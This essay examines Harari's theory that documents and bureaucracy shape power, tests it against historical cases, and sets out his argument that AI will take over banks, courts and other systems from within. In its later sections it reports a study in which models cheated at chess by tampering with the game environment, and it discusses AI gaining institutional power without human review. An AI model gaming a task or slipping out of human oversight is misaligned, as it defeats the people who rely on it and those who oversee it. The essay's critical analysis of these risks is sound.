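# Yuval Noah Harari on documents, bureaucracy and AI as a bureaucrat

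## What Harari means by documents and bureaucracy

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian who began in medieval and military history, took his doctorate at Oxford and has lectured at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of the human species published in English in 2014. His *Nexus*, a history of how people have used information to organise themselves, came out in September 2024, and a paperback with a new afterword followed in 2025. One of its main claims is that written documents, and the offices that store them, changed who holds power in a society. Harari expects AI to gain power in the same way. His claim about documents depends on an unusual idea of what information is.

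### Information as connection

Harari thinks most people hold a "naive view" of information, in which a piece of information is an attempt to represent reality. If the attempt succeeds, we have truth; if it fails, we have a mistake or a lie, and the cure for mistakes and lies is more information. In chapter 1, Harari keeps the ordinary notion of truth as an accurate representation of some part of a shared reality, but he denies that information is essentially tied to truth. He uses "information" to mean whatever connects people or things into a network, whether or not it is true.

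Harari's favourite example is astrology. Roman emperors consulted astrologers before making decisions, and took them seriously enough to make casting a reigning emperor's horoscope a capital offence. The horoscopes were worthless as astronomy but still influenced how emperors ruled. True pictures can connect people too, as when 600 million watched the moon landing in July 1969, but a video claiming that the landing never happened also connects the people who believe it. Music connects people marching in a column without representing anything. Harari says he is defining information only for historians and leaves physics and biology to others, but a few pages later he applies the idea to DNA.

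Justin Smith-Ruiu, a philosopher who reviewed the book for the Washington Post in September 2024, objected to this view of information, on which success comes mostly from shared stories and not from truth. The best answer is Harari's example of the atom bomb in chapter 2. A bomb built on false physics will not explode. But Robert Oppenheimer also needed miners to dig the uranium and farmers to feed the roughly 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project, and he could not learn from physics how to make them all cooperate. So truth is necessary for some kinds of power but seldom enough for any. Harari also says explicitly in chapter 1 that giving up the naive view does not mean giving up truth.

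That reply seems fair, but the definition still has a problem. A horoscope moved an emperor because he thought it was true. Many of the things that connect people do so because people think they represent reality, so representation matters more to Harari's networks than his definition implies. Music and DNA are the clear cases of connection without representation, but neither is much like a bureaucratic document such as a tax register.

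### Three kinds of reality

Harari sorts reality into three levels. Objective reality does not depend on what anyone believes. His example in chapter 1 of *Nexus* is the death of Sarah Aaronsohn, a commander in a Jewish spy ring that worked for the British in Ottoman Palestine. She died on 9 October 1917, and no opinion about her can change the date. Subjective reality exists in individual minds, like the admiration that many Israelis feel for her, though a historian can still be wrong about whether they feel it. Chapter 2 introduces intersubjective reality, which covers things that exist because many minds share a belief in them, such as laws, states, gods, corporations and money. Unlike the calories in a pizza, the price of bitcoin exists only as long as enough people think bitcoin is worth something.

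The philosopher John Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), called such things institutional facts and gave them the formula "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain piece of paper counts as a dollar in the United States. Harari's third level is much the same idea, but Searle was more careful about whether people must hold a belief about each particular object, which matters for documents. Suppose a dollar bill falls from the printing press into a crack in the floor, and nobody ever sees it or thinks about it. Searle argued that it is still a dollar, because people accept the general rule about what counts as money and need no belief about this particular bill.

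A debt in a registry works in the same way. Even if the lender has died and the borrower has forgotten, a clerk who finds the contract will still treat the money as owed. People share a trust in the registry, though hardly anyone needs to know what is in it.

### From stories to filing cabinets

Harari's account of documents begins with shared stories, which he says let strangers cooperate. He uses them to explain how the Catholic Church can have about 1.4 billion members when a person can form close, lasting bonds with a few hundred others at most, and a typical chimpanzee community has between 20 and 60 members. He traces the ability to tell and believe such stories to changes in the brain and in language about seventy thousand years ago. The New Zealand Listener's reviewer points out in *Yuval Noah Harari’s Nexus is poorly reasoned, pompous, deliberately provocative blather* (2024) that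 specialists attacked that claim for lack of evidence when Harari made it in *Sapiens*. His argument about documents needs only the weaker premise that people now cooperate through stories.

Chapter 3 of *Nexus*, "Documents: The Bite of the Paper Tigers", then turns to what stories cannot do, using Zionism as an example. The poet Hayim Nahman Bialik and the political visionary Theodor Herzl helped Jews imagine a state of their own. But stories cannot collect taxes, lay sewers or supply an army. Those tasks require someone to know who owns which plot, what each owner owes, what the treasury has spent and what is left in the stores.

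Knowledge of this kind comes as lists, and people remember stories but forget lists almost at once. In a single village this hardly matters, since the neighbours know whose field is whose. In *Beware the AI bureaucrats*, an essay for the Financial Times, Harari (2024) writes that a king with hundreds of remote villages cannot remember it all. Without knowing who owns what, the king finds it hard to tax them. Large states therefore needed written records, which they first kept on clay tablets.

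A document, as Harari uses the idea, is a lasting written record that an institution treats as settling a matter, such as a deed, a loan contract or a citizenship paper. He claims that where a court goes by the deed to a field, the deed makes someone the owner rather than just describing who owns it. Documents create intersubjective reality, as stories do, but in much more detail. A story can give people a nation, but it takes documents to settle that a particular member of that nation owns a particular field and owes a certain amount on it by the spring.

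Writing makes information harder to retrieve. People can remember facts about their relatives without searching for them, but somebody has to decide where to put each document in an archive, and whoever needs it later has to work out where it went. Harari defines bureaucracy as the solution to this problem: the shelves, drawers, categories and rules that officials use to determine where each document belongs. The word suits this definition because it joins the French for "desk" to a suffix for a kind of government. Its likely inventor was the eighteenth-century economist Vincent de Gournay, according to Mathur (2017), in *Bureaucracy*, an encyclopedia entry on how anthropologists study the subject.

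The German sociologist Max Weber had put files near the centre of his account of bureaucracy a century earlier, in *Economy and Society* (1922). As Mathur summarises it, a bureaucracy has stable rules, a graded hierarchy, expert officials and management based on files. Harari keeps the rules and the files but puts much less emphasis on the hierarchy and the trained official. Weber saw modern bureaucracy as part of a long rationalisation of life in the West, while Harari derives it from the need to record what nobody can remember, such as a tax roll. Harari also leaves open who or what does the filing, which matters for his later argument about AI.

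### What the drawers do to the world

A bureaucracy has to file every document under some category, but the world isn't divided so neatly. Harari's example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which was a biological, historical, mathematical and political event. Universities keep these subjects in separate departments, so anyone who wants to understand the pandemic as a whole has to work against the way the institution organizes knowledge. The categories exist to help people find things, but over time people start to mistake them for divisions in the world itself.

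Harari also sees benefits in bureaucracy. He credits hospitals, sanitation and the tracing of a cholera outbreak in London to the same dull habits of recording and sorting. He thinks every large society needs both mythmakers and bureaucrats. He writes in the prologue that there would have been no Bible if church bureaucrats had not selected, edited and distributed its stories. But the two groups tend to pull in different directions, and he interprets the split between Catholics and Protestants partly as a disagreement over the balance between myth and bureaucracy.

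Harari's discussion of distortion invites comparison with *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott. The book is about legibility, Scott's term for the ways a state simplifies a society so that officials can read it from a distance. His opening case is German forestry from the late eighteenth century on. Foresters wanted to predict how much timber, and so how much revenue, a forest would yield. They began by counting only the wood they could sell, and eventually replanted whole forests with one species in straight rows to make them easier to count. The first crop did well, but later ones sickened because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, insects and mixed soil life, which their tables did not record.

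Scott's case goes further than Harari's. The foresters not only misdescribed the forest but rebuilt it to match the file, and they did so for money. Harari's categories arise from a clerk's rather innocent need to find a document again, while Scott's arise because a treasury wants revenue or an army wants conscripts. Both accounts can be true of the same land register, but they point to different remedies. Better categories will help if the trouble is crude filing, but if the trouble is what the state wants from the people in the file, they may only help it to get more.

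### Why archives make poor drama

Harari thinks that most people hardly understand documents, despite their power, and he blames evolution. For millions of years, the things that mattered in a mammal's life were predators, rivals, mates and kin. The stories people like still draw on these concerns, and he calls them "biological dramas". Robinson's review for Philosophy Now, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, lists several: who will be alpha, us against them, good against evil, and purity against pollution. Paperwork offers none of these. In the Financial Times essay, Harari writes that our minds are ready to fear "death by a tiger, but not death by document".

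His literary evidence includes the *Ramayana*, a Sanskrit epic set among large farming kingdoms that contains little about how they register property or collect taxes. The main exception is Franz Kafka. In *The Trial*, a court arrests Josef K. and prosecutes him for a year without ever telling him the charge, and there is no villain for him to fight.

The New Zealand Listener reviewer found this passage one of the most "inadvertently funny" in the book and imagined Sanskrit poets spending more time on tax policy, though Harari was not asking them to. The reviewer's better point is that Kafka's novel and the television comedy *Yes Minister* exploit our suspicion of bureaucracy and do nothing to reduce it. Harari could accept this without much damage to his argument, since people can distrust a bureaucracy for years and still not know how it works.

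The anthropologist David Graeber noticed the gap before Harari did. In 2006 he asked why his colleagues studied the rituals around birth and marriage but ignored paperwork, when in most societies paperwork has taken over ritual's role of making things socially true. According to Mathur, Graeber's answer was that paperwork is boring, and that great literature apart from Kafka's leaves it out for that reason. Mathur suspects that the greater difficulty is finding a language for it, and adds George Orwell as another writer who found one.

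One piece of fieldwork in Mathur's survey counts against the simplest form of the evolutionary explanation. Yael Navaro-Yashin studied Turkish Cypriots who live with the papers of a state that international law does not recognise, and she found that documents stirred up panic, fear, wit and irony in them. Since people evidently can have strong feelings about documents, Harari would have to make a narrower claim, that they feel the threat but can't follow how it works. Weber offers a rival explanation even for that. He observed that bureaucracies keep their knowledge and intentions secret because secrecy adds to their power. An office that closes its files to outsiders will be hard to write a play about, whatever our ancestors feared, so the literary examples fit either explanation.

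### How much of this is new

The New Zealand Listener reviewer's broader criticism is that the underlying argument of *Nexus* comes from *Sapiens*. Harari partly admits this at the start of Chapter 2, where he says that he has explored the idea in earlier books but that "a brief recap is inescapable". Robyn Arianrhod, writing in Australian Book Review, was more favourable. She thought that he recapitulates *Sapiens* and its successor *Homo Deus* and then develops them within an innovative framework. The plan in Harari's prologue partly supports her view, since it gives shared stories only one chapter. The book then moves on to documents, to how institutions find or fail to find their own errors, and to the contrast between networks that gather information in one hub and networks that spread it around.

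On documents, though, the Listener is more accurate. *Sapiens* already had a chapter on writing, "Memory Overload", which covers the brain's poor memory for numbers, Sumerian record-keeping, and the catalogues and trained clerks that an archive needs. Most of the steps in the theory were in print ten years before *Nexus*, and Weber, Searle and Scott had covered much of it before that. Harari's own contribution is to connect these ideas through his odd definition of information. *Sapiens* treated writing mainly as a remedy for bad memory, whereas *Nexus* groups a land register with a horoscope and a scripture, so Harari can ask of all three whom they connect and who gains power from the connection.

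## The historical cases: clay tablets, cholera and a lost citizenship

Harari supports his theory with a few historical cases, most of them in chapter 3 of *Nexus*. In nearly all of them, the records don't match the facts. A total is wrong, a borrower has repaid a loan but the tablet recording it is still in a box, or a family has lived somewhere for years but lacks the right paper. People's responses to these mismatches are a good test of how much power the documents had.

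### The sheep tally

Harari describes Mesopotamian clay tablets on which scribes counted deliveries of sheep and goats. On one tablet, the entries do not add up to the total. He infers that documents did not need to be accurate to become powerful.

The Science Museum of Minnesota's *Counting Sheep in Sumer* explains how such accounts worked. A scribe wrote a small tablet for each transaction, giving the goods, the people involved and the date. From time to time, each office copied the entries from its small tablets onto a large summary. One summary covers the sheep and goats that came in and went out over ten days under Amar-Suen, a king of the twenty-first century BC. Modern scholars can sometimes trace a summary back to the small tablets. The specialist article *The Year* matches a large account from the city of Umma to twelve of its source tablets, now held in collections from Istanbul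 to Florida.

So a colleague with the small tablets could have caught a wrong total. Scholars also check the clay before they blame the scribe, since a modern copyist may have misread a number. The tally is therefore a rather weak example for Harari's purpose, because it shows only that scribes made mistakes while trying to count real animals, which nobody doubts. For the tablet to have created a reality of its own, some official would have had to be held responsible for the number written on it rather than the number of animals in the pen. That may well have happened, but a wrong total isn't evidence that it did.

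### Killing a loan

The loan tablets are a much better case. They come from Assyrian merchants who lived nearly four thousand years ago at Kanesh, in central Anatolia, where they sold tin and textiles from their home city of Assur for silver and gold. When a borrower repaid a loan, the merchants spoke of "killing" the tablet. Harari concludes that the tablet was the debt, not just a record of it, so the debt remained if the borrower paid but nobody killed the tablet.

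Excavators and local villagers have dug more than 23,000 tablets out of the site. Veenhof, in *The Archives of Old Assyrian Traders*, explains how a debt-note was "killed". The note was a tablet inside a clay envelope, and the parties and witnesses pressed their seals into the envelope to give the note legal force. On repayment the creditor returned the note and someone broke the envelope. The bare tablet no longer had legal force, and a trader might keep it for his accounts, which would explain why the archives contain so many debt-notes without envelopes. In one agreement the parties speak of one tablet "smashing" the other, but killing usually seems to have meant cancelling.

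This fits Harari's reading so far, but merchants could also settle a debt without the tablet. If a borrower paid when the creditor did not have the note to hand, the borrower received a quittance, a witnessed receipt stating that the note would be invalid if it ever turned up. The Met's *Cuneiform tablet* describes one for a man named Suen-nada, who had paid ten talents of copper, roughly 300 kilograms. The old note could therefore outlast the debt, which is a difficulty for Harari's reading.

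People could also lose a tablet without losing the rights it recorded. When one quittance went missing, the merchants' organisation at Kanesh summoned the people who had sealed it, and they swore to the payment before the dagger of the god Assur. The merchants called this "reviving" the tablet. In another dispute, the assembly of Assur ruled that a debt had to be confirmed by "his tablets or his witnesses". Veenhof finds that the courts gave the two equal weight, and people used whichever they had. Two of the assembly's verdicts refer to a law on a stone slab that required witnesses to confirm claims against a dead trader.

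If the document is the debt, a good enough forgery should create a debt. But a court that exposes a forged deed rules that there never was a debt, not that the debt ended when the forgery was discovered. Veenhof reports no forged debt-note from Kanesh, but he does mention a man accused of handing over invalid tablets as pledges. That accusation makes sense only if someone can hold a tablet without having a good claim. Harari could reply that someone can use an undetected forgery to collect your silver just as effectively as a real note. That's true, so he ought to claim that documents have great power over what a creditor can collect, which is not always what the debtor owes.

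Some evidence from Kanesh favours his stronger version. About a dozen debt-notes contain a clause making whoever holds the tablet the creditor, the earliest known use of that device. Merchants gave debt-notes as pledges and left them to their heirs, and Veenhof compares them to clay money. He also found a man who was ready to draw up a contract saying that he owed his brother's creditor exactly what his brother owed. Veenhof thinks the loan was fictitious and the man only wanted to give the creditor security. Harari is close to right about bearer notes and contracts like this one. In an ordinary loan, however, the tablet was strong proof of the debt, and the borrower had good reason to want it back.

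These archives were also private, which makes the case awkward for a theory about bureaucracy. The merchants kept them in the strong-rooms of their own houses, in boxes with clay labels. One trader, Ennam-Assur, wrote home to tell his wife Nuhshatum and an associate which container to search for a particular testimony. Veenhof thinks Nuhshatum could not read, so the associate was probably there to identify the tablet. By Harari's definition this household had solved the retrieval problem, with hardly any officials involved. The merchants' court backed the documents, but the traders themselves gained most from good filing.

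### Fields, neighbours and kings

Harari argues that before writing, a field was yours if your neighbours agreed that it was, and showed it by not building there or taking the harvest without your permission. They might accept your right to farm it but deny that you could sell it to foreigners. Once courts went by titles written on clay tablets, someone with the right tablet could win the field even if the neighbours had picked its fruit for years, while someone without one lost even with the neighbours' support. An owner could sell to a stranger by handing over the tablet. A distant office could also keep the records, tax the land and pay soldiers with the money.

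Each step is plausible, but the story is too simple as history. Harari's essay gives no date or village for the change, and early land sales could mix the two systems. The Obelisk of Manishtushu, an inscribed stone now in the Louvre, records a king of Akkad buying large estates in the twenty-third century BC. The text lists the sellers' relatives, who were also paid, and witnesses, whom the king fed. The king seems to have wanted the consent of local people even though he had scribes to record the sale.

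Harari adds that the rule about paper titles still holds today, which is only partly true. Roman law let a person who had held land in good faith for two years become its owner. Under a related rule in English law, adverse possession, a squatter who stays long enough can sometimes defeat the title holder's claim. These exceptions exist because courts have never been entirely willing to ignore who lives on the land and farms it.

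The last step, from titles to taxes and armies, is the hardest to establish. A ruler who already collects taxes has good reason to set up a register, so registers could as easily be a result of state power as a cause of it. The Incas drew labour from millions of people and kept their accounts on knotted cords, without writing. Their empire suggests that a large state needs records of some kind. This is most of what Harari's theory requires, but it is weaker than the claim that written documents made the state possible.

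### John Snow and the death registers

Harari also uses the London doctor John Snow to show that paperwork can save lives. At the end of August 1854 cholera broke out in Soho, where it killed 616 people. Most doctors blamed bad air, but Snow suspected the water. He asked the General Register Office, which kept the official record of deaths, for a list of the local victims. Snow reported in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855) that nearly all the deaths he looked into had happened a short walk from the pump in Broad Street. Only ten were in houses clearly nearer to another pump, and in five of those cases the family told him they always sent to Broad Street because they preferred the water.

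Historians have long doubted the popular story that Snow then ended the epidemic by having the handle taken off the pump. Gavi's *John Snow and the Pump Handle of Public Health* quotes Edwin Lankester, a local doctor, who remembered that nobody in the parish had believed Snow, but that "the pump was closed and the plague was stayed". McLeod, in *Our sense of Snow*, treats the story as a myth of medical geography, a field that claims Snow for his dot-map of the deaths. Brody, Rip and colleagues, in *Map-making and myth-making in Broad Street*, argue that he had worked out his theory well before he drew the map. When the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine celebrated Snow's 200th birthday in 2013, its own historians rolled their eyes, according to LSHTM's *The myth of John Snow and the long shadow of nineteenth century public health*.

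Snow was more careful than his admirers about crediting the pump's closure. He wrote that many residents had fled and that new attacks had already fallen sharply before the parish closed the pump, so he could not tell whether closing it had made any difference.

All this barely weakens Harari's point, which is about the records. They were useful again in 1855, when Henry Whitehead, a curate who had set out to prove Snow wrong, noticed an entry for a baby girl at 40 Broad Street who had fallen ill just before the outbreak. Her mother, Sarah Lewis, had emptied the washing water into a cesspit beside the well, which is probably how the cholera got into the well.

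Snow's work in south London provided even stronger evidence. Two companies sold water there, often to houses in the same street. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company still supplied contaminated water, while the Lambeth Company had moved its intake upstream to a cleaner stretch of the Thames. Brody and colleagues describe how Snow recognised this as a natural experiment and went door to door to find out which company had supplied the victims' homes. By his count, there were 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, and 37 per 10,000 supplied by Lambeth.

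One government office kept the registers Snow used, but in 1855 a scientific committee of another, the General Board of Health, considered his explanation of the Soho outbreak and saw no reason to adopt it. Clerks had supplied the evidence, and a doctor and a curate who worked for neither office interpreted it. So the case is good evidence that dull records can help save lives when outsiders have access to them. It is weaker evidence for bureaucracy in general, because the officials responsible for public health were among those Snow had to persuade.

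### Bruno's citizenship

In the last case, Harari's grandfather Bruno lost his Romanian citizenship when an antisemitic government made Jews prove their status with documents. Harari cites this to explain why he can sympathise with people who distrust official papers.

Historical sources confirm the background. *The Legal Status of Jewish Properties*, a scholarly article, identifies the measure as Law no. 169 of 21 January 1938, which the government of Octavian Goga and Alexandru Cuza passed and King Carol II signed. It mostly affected Jews who had become citizens after 1919, many of them in Bukovina and Bessarabia, provinces that Romania gained after the First World War. According to the official results, published in November 1939, officials examined 617,396 people and took citizenship from 225,222 of them, more than 36 per cent. Those who lost it became aliens, who had to pay a special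 tax and could work only under restrictions.

According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *225,222 Rumanian Jews, Citizenship Lost, Now Face Emigration, Tatarescu Hints*, 33 per cent of those who lost their citizenship, about 74,000 people, officially lost it because they had not supplied the papers in time. The state did not need to accuse them of anything. The agency took the figure as a sign of how many obstacles officials had put in their way. In October 1939, for instance, the government extended the deadline for filing proofs of citizenship but excluded Jewish inhabitants from the extension. At Kanesh, sworn witnesses could replace a lost tablet, whereas in Romania a person could lose citizenship because a certificate was late.

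This is Harari's strongest case, but the antisemitism came before the paperwork. Yad Vashem's *Roots of Romanian Antisemitism* traces the idea to the platform of Cuza's earlier party, which called for "the complete elimination of the Jews" from the country's life. It proposed to revoke any grant of citizenship that lacked proper documentation, expel Jews from rural areas and seize their land. In December 1936, more than a year before Goga's law, a parliamentary commission took up a bill to review the citizenship lists. Bruno lost his citizenship because politicians wanted to strip Jews of their rights and found that they could do it by demanding papers, not because a clerk's categories were clumsy.

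The documents still mattered, because they turned a party's programme into 225,222 separate rulings that employers and tax offices could apply. They also made the programme look lawful. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Rumanian Supreme Court Upholds Citizenship Revision Law* reported that the country's highest court ruled against a man who had appealed on the ground that the constitution guaranteed equality regardless of origin or religion. *The Legal Status of Jewish Properties* says the loss of citizenship later made it possible to deport people to Transnistria, where a great many died in 1941 and 1942.

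### Cases chosen to fit

Harari picked these cases because they illustrate his theory. They are enough to show that a mechanism exists, since the Romanian review makes clear that a person can lose citizenship over a missing document. They can't show how often this happens. Measuring that would take something like a large set of disputes in which documents contradicted witnesses, with a count of how often each prevailed. A few examples also can't establish that writing caused states to form. A historian would have to compare societies that adopted writing with similar ones that did not, and check whether archives or tax collection came first.

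*The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, accuses Harari of contorting the fall of the Roman Republic to fit his argument. He attributes the fall to weak information networks without mentioning failed land reform or political brinkmanship. The reviewer argues that strong networks helped bring the republic down. Julius Caesar spent nine years fighting in Gaul but stayed famous in Rome by rushing home his *Commentaries*, which people probably recited to large audiences. The review admits that Harari sometimes retreats to the milder claim that Rome's communications could not have supported a mass democracy across the empire.

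Caesar was addressing a public, so his example doesn't bear directly on deeds and debt-notes. But the broader complaint, that Harari passes over "inconvenient details", does apply to one of the document cases. He claims that a debt lasted as long as its tablet did, and he leaves out the quittances and sworn witnesses of Kanesh, which disprove this.

The historian Daniel Immerwahr made a related criticism in his Atlantic review, *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision* (2024), comparing Harari to Silicon Valley's ideal chatbot, which "boils all of history down to bullet points". The Week quoted the review's remark about Harari's "taste for provocative simplifications" and its compliment that he writes well "at the scale of the species". The criticism applies most to the land story, where Harari covers some five thousand years of property law in a few paragraphs. It hardly applies to Bruno's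 story, because Harari follows one man and the law and the numbers behind the story check out.

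## Why Harari expects AI to gain power through bureaucracy

A clay tablet could not collect a debt. A creditor had to find it in a box, and a court had to act on it. Documents have always needed people to read them and do something about them, and Harari thinks AI is ending that dependence. His argument, pieced together from *Nexus* and from what he has written and said since, goes roughly like this:

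1. Bureaucracy is an artificial environment in which people who are good with documents can move money, land and soldiers.
2. Inside it, a narrow skill is enough to give someone great power.
3. AI handles words and records better than people do, or soon will.
4. Unlike a clay tablet, AI can make decisions, and it can deal with other computers with no human between them.
5. Banks, employers, courts and armies will let AI make more and more of their decisions.
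6. AI can therefore take over these systems from within, and has no need to rebel.

Harari illustrates the first two steps with a lawyer. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine in autumn 2024, he imagines dropping the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States on the savannah. The lawyer can't make shoes or bake a cookie, and is weaker than any lion or elephant. But inside the American legal system, the lawyer is more powerful than all the world's lions together. In the Financial Times essay from that autumn, Harari adds that lions' survival now depends on lawyers moving documents around.

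The comparison leaves out that a lawyer has power because a client hired her and a judge will listen to her. Someone who has merely memorised the tax code can't do much with it. So skill with documents isn't enough, and the argument also depends on the fifth step, in which institutions give AI a position. Harari mostly states that step as a forecast, but he grants that AI officials may make the systems more efficient and even fairer, which would be a good reason to appoint them.

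In chapter 6 of *Nexus*, Harari explains that computers can deal with each other directly. In older networks, every chain of communication had to include people, since no document could read another. He imagines a computer that posts a false news story, a second that spots the story and warns others to block it, and a third that interprets this activity as a sign of political crisis and sells shares. Other trading programs follow, and the market falls before any person notices.

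Something similar happened on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index dropped nearly a thousand points and recovered most of the loss within the hour. American regulators traced the "flash crash" to one large automated sell order, whose effect other trading programs amplified. But a person had chosen to place that order, and prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the key futures contract for five seconds. Computers can therefore set off chains of reactions in one another, but people can build in safeguards to interrupt them.

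### From idiot savants to native bureaucrats

In 2024 Harari's argument started from the weakness of AI. He called the AI systems of the time "idiot savants" that could play chess, fold proteins or compose texts but could not build a robot army. AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, could not bake cookies. He therefore thought films like *The Terminator* had taught people to fear the wrong thing.

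General models now work as agents across many fields, so that description is out of date, but Harari's argument doesn't depend on it. If a program that can do only one thing can gain power inside a bank, a more capable one can too, and a general agent could read the loan application, draft the contract and later prepare the claim against the borrower. But Harari loses his reason for dismissing a robot rebellion in the near future, which was that "the technology is just not there". He has shown that AI wouldn't need to rebel to gain power, but not that it couldn't rebel.

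Nathan Gardels, Noema's editor and one of Harari's interviewers, relied more than Harari did on the old premise that AI systems are narrow. In *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, he compared AI bureaucrats to the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. The philosopher Hannah Arendt had seen Eichmann as a man who carried out policy without thinking about it, and Gardels expected the same of narrow systems unaware of any moral context. A general model can discuss the ethics of an eviction at length, so ignorance of ethics would no longer be the problem, though whether such a model thinks in Arendt's sense is an open question.

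By 2026 Harari no longer based his argument on AI's narrowness. On 21 May he gave the Tanner Lecture on Human Values at Oxford, and the video's description calls AIs "native bureaucrats" because they can remember laws, transactions and scriptures far better than any human. He also addressed the objection that AI is strong only in narrow environments such as chess and would be helpless in a jungle. According to Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, a summary of the lecture, he answered that all intelligence depends on an environment, and that people too live in one they have spent millennia building. He compared data to the oxygen that ancient microbes released into the air, which made the planet fit for some organisms and dangerous for others. He said people are now filling the world with data, which suits AI.

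He gave the same answer at the Milan Leadership Forum, in a talk published on 30 October. There he replaced the lawyer with a banker who cannot use an axe but can clear a forest by moving documents through the financial system.

This answers the jungle objection, because a banker alone in a jungle would not do well either. But depending on an environment is also a weakness. The microbes needed no help to maintain the oxygen supply. A banker can use documents to get a forest cleared only if loggers turn up for work and the police keep protesters out, and a bank's computers need electricity and repairs. Harari has shown that AI could be very powerful in a world built for it, but not that the people who maintain that world would have no say.

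Mark Neely, a Sydney consultant who advises on AI governance, makes a different complaint about the Milan talk. In *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)* (2026), he says it offers forecasts and analogies with "more elegance than evidence". That seems right about the oxygen analogy, which doesn't show how likely the change is or how long it would take. But Neely accepts a narrower claim, that a system has institutional power once an organisation connects its outputs to decisions, money and permissions, whatever anyone calls it. The lawyer story left this out, and people can check it. For example, a bank's directors can find out which payments and refusals its software already triggers without a human signature.

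### What words can do

The critic Steven Poole complains of sweeping generalisation in Harari's writing, and Harari's use of "bureaucracy" is a good test of that complaint. In chapter 3 of *Nexus*, the word has a fairly definite meaning, the drawers and rules that let officials find a document again. The Tanner Lecture's description applies it to law, finance and religion, and the Financial Times essay also applies it to social media platforms. These fields differ greatly in how much of their work consists of documents, and an AI that knew canon law better than any bishop would still not hold a bishop's office.

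In October 2026 Harari went further and told an audience in London that AI will take over everything made of words. His remarks on religion, printed in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), are more careful. He said AI can take over a religion if its followers believe that a text ultimately controls everything, and he urged people to ask what they are beyond words. This answers the worry about bishops, but if religion can have a part that words don't capture, so can law and banking, and Harari would need to work out how large that part is in each.

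The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek doubts Harari's premise about language. Responding to a short talk by Harari in *HARARI'S 2030s* (2026), he agrees that humanity as we knew it is ending and describes language as becoming detached from the "vulnerable apes" who used it. But he asks whether language still functions as language without a subject who speaks it. He also asks whether AI has an unconscious, or can decide freely in the way he thinks people can.

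This hardly matters for much of Harari's argument. According to Video Highlight, he said in the Tanner Lecture that there was no evidence that AI feels anything, only that it can describe feelings convincingly. A refusal letter has the same effect on a borrower whether or not anyone meant it. Žižek's question matters more for promises. People presumably trusted the sworn witnesses at Kanesh because the witnesses had something to fear if they lied, and it is harder to say what an AI would have to lose.

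That problem became more concrete in June 2026, when Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, announced a new legal category for non-human companies. According to Harari's *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (2026), the Italian version of a Financial Times article, these companies could own property, hire staff, sue people and give money to political campaigns, with AI making the decisions. They could have human shareholders but wouldn't need them. Harari had warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January that governments might one day recognise AIs as legal persons, and he writes that he never imagined it would take only four months.

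An AI inside a bank uses the bank's authority, but the proposal would remove that limit by letting a company of this sort hold deeds and contracts in its own name. Harari compares such a company to the Dutch East India Company, which burned down Jayakarta in 1619, built Batavia in its place and ruled an Asian empire from there for the benefit of its shareholders. This comparison is better than the one with oxygen because the Dutch company was also a legal invention that came to govern people, though it had warships and men willing to sail them as well.

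### Tool or agent

Since 2024, Harari's most repeated claim has been that AI is an agent, not a tool. In July 2026 he told Antonio Jiménez Barca of El País, in *Yuval Noah Harari*, that a tool makes no decisions and is fully controlled by its user, while an agent makes decisions. A knife is a tool because it cannot choose whether to cut salad or murder someone. In Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), which includes a transcript of the Davos session, he describes AI as a knife that can make that choice by itself. In the Tanner Lecture, he gave the example of a coffee machine that learns what its owner likes and starts deciding for itself what to make.

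His evidence is that AI does things its makers did not plan. AlphaGo beat the world Go champion in 2016 by inventing a new way to play. He also cites a study by Palisade Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, in which models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek played against a strong chess program. When the models were losing, they often cheated by tampering with the game's environment.

One objection is that people still chose the goals. Google's engineers wanted a program that won at Go, and they got one. The chess players fit this objection less easily, since most people wouldn't count sabotage as winning at chess, but they too were pursuing an aim that someone had given them. Harari could accept all this, because an estate agent also works towards a client's goal and still makes decisions that the client did not foresee. But the estate agent is then both an agent and, in a sense,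 the client's instrument, so calling AI an agent doesn't settle who is in charge.

In the Noema interview, Harari said everyone he had talked to about the war in Gaza agreed that AI had greatly sped up the Israeli army's search for targets, but they disagreed about who was giving the orders. Some told him that soldiers bombed whatever the system picked out, with very little review. Others said that analysts checked all the evidence before every strike. Harari wasn't sure whom to believe and thought the practice had probably varied during the war. If so, the same software could have only advised the army in one month and come close to giving the orders in another, depending on how long analysts spent on each file.

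Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) treats this as something people can choose. It recommends AI that strengthens individuals over AI that automates the decisions of a central authority. It considers it acceptable for independent judges to pick their own models as tools, but concerning for one big company's product to be used throughout the judiciary. The essay also mentions a text written entirely by AI that became law because lawmakers in Brazil voted for it in 2023.

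The political scientist Henry Farrell rejects the terms of the dispute. He lectured at Oxford the day before Harari did, and the Blavatnik School of Government (2026) announced his subject as AI as a "social technology", rather than an ordinary technology like electricity or a machine agent that might replace us. *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), which Farrell wrote with Alison Gopnik and colleagues, makes the same case by comparing large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which all organise what many people know. On this view, AI is more like a new kind of bureaucracy than a new bureaucrat. This fits Harari's definition of information as connection rather well. It fits less well once a model starts sending payments and signing contracts, when his word "agent" seems more natural.

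### Algorithms in the editor's chair

Social media is Harari's main evidence that a takeover from within has already happened. For centuries editors decided what the public read, and the job made some of them powerful. Lenin edited *Iskra* before he ruled Russia, and Mussolini made his name at *Il Popolo d'Italia*. Now algorithms choose what appears in people's feeds. Companies such as Facebook and YouTube set them to increase engagement, meaning the time and attention users give a platform. In Harari's account, the algorithms learned that hate, fear and greed increased engagement most, although no executive had asked for hatred.

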